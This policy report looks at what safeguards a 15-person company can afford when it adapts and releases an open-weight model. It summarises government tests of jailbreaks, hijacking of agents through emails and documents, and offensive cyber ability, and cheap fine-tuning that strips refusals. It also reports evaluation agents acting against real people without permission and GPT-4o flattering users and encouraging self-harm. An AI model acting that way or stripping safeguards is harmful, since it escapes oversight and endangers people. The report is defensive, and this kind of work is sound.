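Government testers have closely examined two of the models a small company might build on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, which is small for a developer at this level, though investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own for the model.

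CAISI wrote 30 plainly malicious requests for hacking help and tested GLM-5.2 on them with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of the requests in both cases. It also resisted all 31 public attacks that tried to hijack an agent through emails, calendar entries or documents. But it never refused any of ten longer tasks that required it to develop working attack software and had no openly malicious framing. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones.

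The comparison with American models is uneven. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use in its own service. The bare model is still the right one to test for a company that plans to build on the download. Such a company also wouldn't want the model to refuse every request related to attacks, because its customers may need help investigating one, as Hugging Face did.

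*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a newer model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work either. In a simulated company network with 32 steps between entry and full control, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real one should be harder to attack. A company that adapts such a model also acquires these abilities, with very little to restrain them.

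### A company of 15 people

Suppose a company of 15 people adapts an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters to help laboratory technicians. The model explains equipment, checks experimental protocols and writes short programs for analysing data. The company sells access to 400 customers through its own servers, which cost $100,000 a month to run. It also wants to release the weights (the trained parameters), because some laboratories can't send their data to outside servers. Two of its engineers look after safety alongside other work.

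The table sets out what five common mitigations would ask of it. The staff times are rough estimates.

| Mitigation | Where the company can learn it | What it needs | Once others hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | A public paper with free code | An engineer for two or three weeks; labelled documents; modest computing for its own data, far more for a base model | Lasts longest, with gaps |
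| Refusal training | Public papers; the base model's documentation | An engineer for about two weeks; a few thousand examples; a few days on rented graphics cards | Cheap to remove |
| Safety classifier | Free models and their documentation | Part of an engineer's time; a few hundred labelled conversations; computing on every request | Anyone can switch it off |
| Account monitoring | Other developers' reports on misuse | Someone to review alarms; usage logs; hardly any computing | Stops working |
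| Expert testing | Test methods and free software from government institutes | Specialists in biology and security; unpublished questions; isolated machines | Results may not hold for altered copies |

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from a model's training data leaves the model without that knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their software flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, and more than 90 per cent of documents passed this check. The strictest version of the filter discarded every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless.

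The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also stayed largely ignorant of biological threats when the team retrained them on up to 300 million tokens of related text across 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the parameters). They were more than ten times as resistant to this retraining as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training.

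The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 graphics cards. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour per card, it cost about $7,200. But only the developer of a base model can filter the data it is trained on. The 15-person company starts from a model that has already been trained, so it has to look for one whose developer filtered the data. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models for research and did not train them to compete with other models of that size.

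The company can use the free code to filter its own training documents, and it should, because adapting the model could undo the base developer's work. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by training them on more biology text, and training on a set of microbiology manuals might have some of the same effect. However, filtering would make the product worse at answering questions about pathogens, which some of the technicians need to ask.

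Even if filtering keeps a model from learning a subject, the model can still use a textbook or paper that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found an additional safeguard that helped against this, but none of their defences withstood retraining combined with supplied documents.

Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it can keep a model from learning a whole scientific field, but does much less against toxic language or on very narrow topics. It is an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. One attempt to filter data for OpenAI's gpt-oss had little effect. The two papers share their lead authors, so the later one is not an independent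 check of the earlier. UK AISI, whose staff helped write both, calls the evidence early and says it is unclear how precisely filtering can work in practice.

### Refusals that others can remove

The base model probably already has some refusal training, and the company's first task is to preserve it. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which even harmless further training made a fairly safe model more likely to behave harmfully. An engineer can check for this by putting the same 200 harmful and 200 harmless questions to the model before and after each adaptation. If the base model refused 190 of the harmful questions and the adapted model refuses only 150, she can mix examples of refusal into the training data and try again. She can then use the harmless questions to check whether the model has started refusing ordinary requests, such as questions about bleach.

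This works for customers who use the company's servers, but someone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away again. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports second-hand that an expert did this to Kimi K2.5 in a test, with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. Refusals on standard benchmarks fell from 100 per cent to 5 per cent, and the model kept nearly all its abilities. The result fits other findings, including Casper and colleagues' count of thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

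Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers to build such protection into open weights. It calls one method, Tampering Attack Resistance, promising, but notes that the field is young and technically demanding. O'Brien and colleagues considered the method for their experiments but left it out because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run, and because in earlier tests it had resisted retraining poorly and made the model less fluent.

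The results that inventors report for these defences have also been unreliable. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have undone even the best of these defences within several hundred steps of retraining. A company with two part-time safety engineers would do better to have them work on other measures.

### What a classifier would cost

A classifier is the easiest of the five mitigations to price because it raises the computing bill by a roughly fixed percentage. The table shows the added cost at three such percentages, based on the company's bill of $100,000 a month.

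| Safeguard | Calculation | Added cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | $100,000 × 0.237 | $23,700 |
| Anthropic's newer probe and classifier | $100,000 × 0.237 × 0.035 | about $830 |
| Downloaded classifier with 3 billion parameters, one question per text | $100,000 × 3 / 70 | about $4,300 |

The first line uses the overhead that Sharma and colleagues reported. The second is 3.5 per cent of the first, because Cunningham and colleagues measured their system against the older one. Both shares would differ on another model. The third line is based on the assumption that the cost of reading a text rises in proportion to the number of parameters. This estimate excludes the extra text of the policy itself. It also multiplies with the number of questions, so three questions would cost about $13,000.

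The company could copy Anthropic's newer design, since it holds the weights and can attach a probe. The design would cost $830 a month, plus $30,000 for engineering if the work took one engineer two months at $15,000 a month. Compared with a downloaded classifier used with one question, it would save about $3,500 a month, so the company would recover the $30,000 in eight to nine months. With three questions, that would take two to three months. The company would do best to start with the downloaded classifier, find out how many questions it needs, and then decide whether to switch.

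Staff will cost more than computing in either case, because someone has to label conversations and review the alarms. A general classifier may also raise far more false alarms in a microbiology laboratory than elsewhere, because the laboratory's ordinary questions resemble the ones the classifier is meant to catch.

None of this protects the downloaded version, where users can leave out the classifier because it is a separate program. The company should still ship the classifier with the weights and turn it on by default. A hospital laboratory has no reason to remove it, and it will catch mistakes and requests from curious students.

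### Watching 400 customers

Account monitoring suits this company well despite its size, because it sells to only 400 laboratories and can ask each for an address, an institution and a contact person. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can't know who they all are. Someone who spends half a day a week reviewing the ten accounts with the most alarms will soon know which customers study viruses professionally. She can learn what else to look for from larger developers' threat reports, such as a customer suddenly asking about subjects unrelated to its work.

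Few small companies appear to monitor their AI systems. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, 48 per cent of organisations monitored the systems they had in use for accuracy, changes in performance and misuse, but only 9 per cent of small companies did. The respondents seem mostly to be businesses that use AI, so the figure is only weak evidence about companies that develop models. Surveys of safety staff at small model developers are hard to find, so proposals to help these companies rest on guesses about how many people they have.

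Once the weights are public, the company can't see what anyone does with them, but it may still be able to recognise a copy. Casper and colleagues describe statistical methods that can tell whether one model descends from another, even after changes. If a version without safeguards appeared on a public platform, the company could use them to show that it came from its model and ask the platform to take it down, though copies on private machines would remain.

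### Testing before release

Expert testing costs the most relative to what the company has. If it hired a biologist and a security specialist at $1,200 a day each for 20 working days, the period the EU Code suggests for most evaluations, it would pay $48,000, nearly half its monthly serving bill. The experts would also need good questions. UK AISI has more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry, with PhD holders' scores for comparison, and keeps the questions private so that models can't learn the answers.

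Tests of hacking ability also need machines that are fully isolated from outside networks. UK AISI has reported that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. If a national institute can make this mistake, a company whose engineers have never built a test network should leave such tests to someone else.

The company can narrow the question, though, because anyone can already download the base model. Releasing the adapted one adds danger only where the adaptation has made it more capable or easier to misuse. A cheaper test is to ask both models the same questions. Suppose that, of 300 questions about dangerous biology, the base model answers 60 per cent correctly and the adapted model 63 per cent. The margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points, so the rise could easily be chance. Comparing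 the two models question by question would narrow the margin. A rise to 75 per cent would be a clear reason to bring in the biologist.

The test should include a copy of the model with its refusals removed, because some users will remove them. Even the largest developers rarely run such a test. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported one before release.

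The company can also delay its decision. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. If the company sells access for six months before it releases the weights, it can find and fix such faults while its fixes still reach every user. The laboratories that can't send data outside will have to wait, or run an early copy under a contract that forbids passing it on.

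### Remedies for missing staff

Developers and governments have proposed several ways to help companies like this one, and have tried some of them.

National institutes have the clearest record of success. Davies describes how his team worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its Constitutional Classifiers, to find and help fix vulnerabilities, but these companies needed the help least. Institutes choose models mainly for their capability, and UK AISI had tested just over 30 advanced systems in two years, so a laboratory assistant built on another developer's model would rank low. Institutes have also published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which can help anyone choosing a base model. The assessments list weaknesses but not whether the developers fixed them, and for GLM-5.2 no fix could reach the copies already in circulation.

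The institutes' free software is easier for small companies to get. Besides the Inspect test software, UK AISI offers optstop, which keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. In comparing two models, the company would spend computing power on the questions where they seem to differ. Optstop saves money on running tests, but someone still has to write them and interpret the results.

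The EU's AI Office can offer the company less help, because the support it may give small signatories is for models with systemic risk, and the company's model is below that threshold. The office would need a separate programme to help the many firms that adapt models.

Governments have tried shared AI testing facilities, but mostly for purposes other than testing models for biological and cyber misuse. The EU has co-funded several since 2023, for AI in health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. In 2025 a pilot in Singapore paired companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms, but it examined finished applications, not a model's knowledge of weapons. A shared facility for biological and cyber misuse would make economic sense because most of its costs are fixed. If a set of private questions and an isolated network cost $500,000 to build, no company of 15 people would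 pay for them alone, but 25 companies could split the cost at $20,000 each. The facility would have to guard the questions closely. It would also need a rule for what happens when a model fails, because a company that feared an automatic report to a regulator might choose not to have its model tested.

Cloud hosts offer a quicker fix. Amazon and Microsoft already sell filters alongside the computing power they rent out, so the company could switch one on without running a classifier itself, and the host would keep it up to date. Unlike a small company, a host also sees attacks on many customers at once. But the host's general categories may block legitimate microbiology, and the company would depend on a filter it can't inspect. The filter also wouldn't protect against misuse by laboratories that run the weights themselves. It is unclear how much such filters add to open-weight models. CAISI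 deliberately ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and notes that tests through a commercial host might give different results. An institute could find out fairly cheaply by running the same 30 requests through several hosts.

Simplified guidance is the cheapest remedy, and much already exists, including OWASP's list of common risks and the Frontier Model Forum's report on mitigations. Little of it addresses companies that adapt a model and release the weights. Such a company would need to read early on that its own training can weaken the model's refusals, and that a filter on its servers won't protect copies that others download. It is unknown whether guidance changes what small companies do. A funder could find out by giving a short guide to half of a group of small providers and testing the whole group's models three months later.

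Developers of base models could also help by filtering the training data before anyone adapts the model. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judges mitigations for open-weight models still immature overall, and filtering has the gaps described above. But the developer pays for filtering only once, and companies that adapt the model get the protection even if they have no safety staff. If filtering cost $7,200 and 500 companies adapted the model, that would be about $14 per company. A larger model with more training data would cost more to filter, though probably still little per company. Deciding what to filter is a harder problem than the cost, because the base developer would be choosing for all 500 companies, including some that sell to microbiologists, who may need the information removed.
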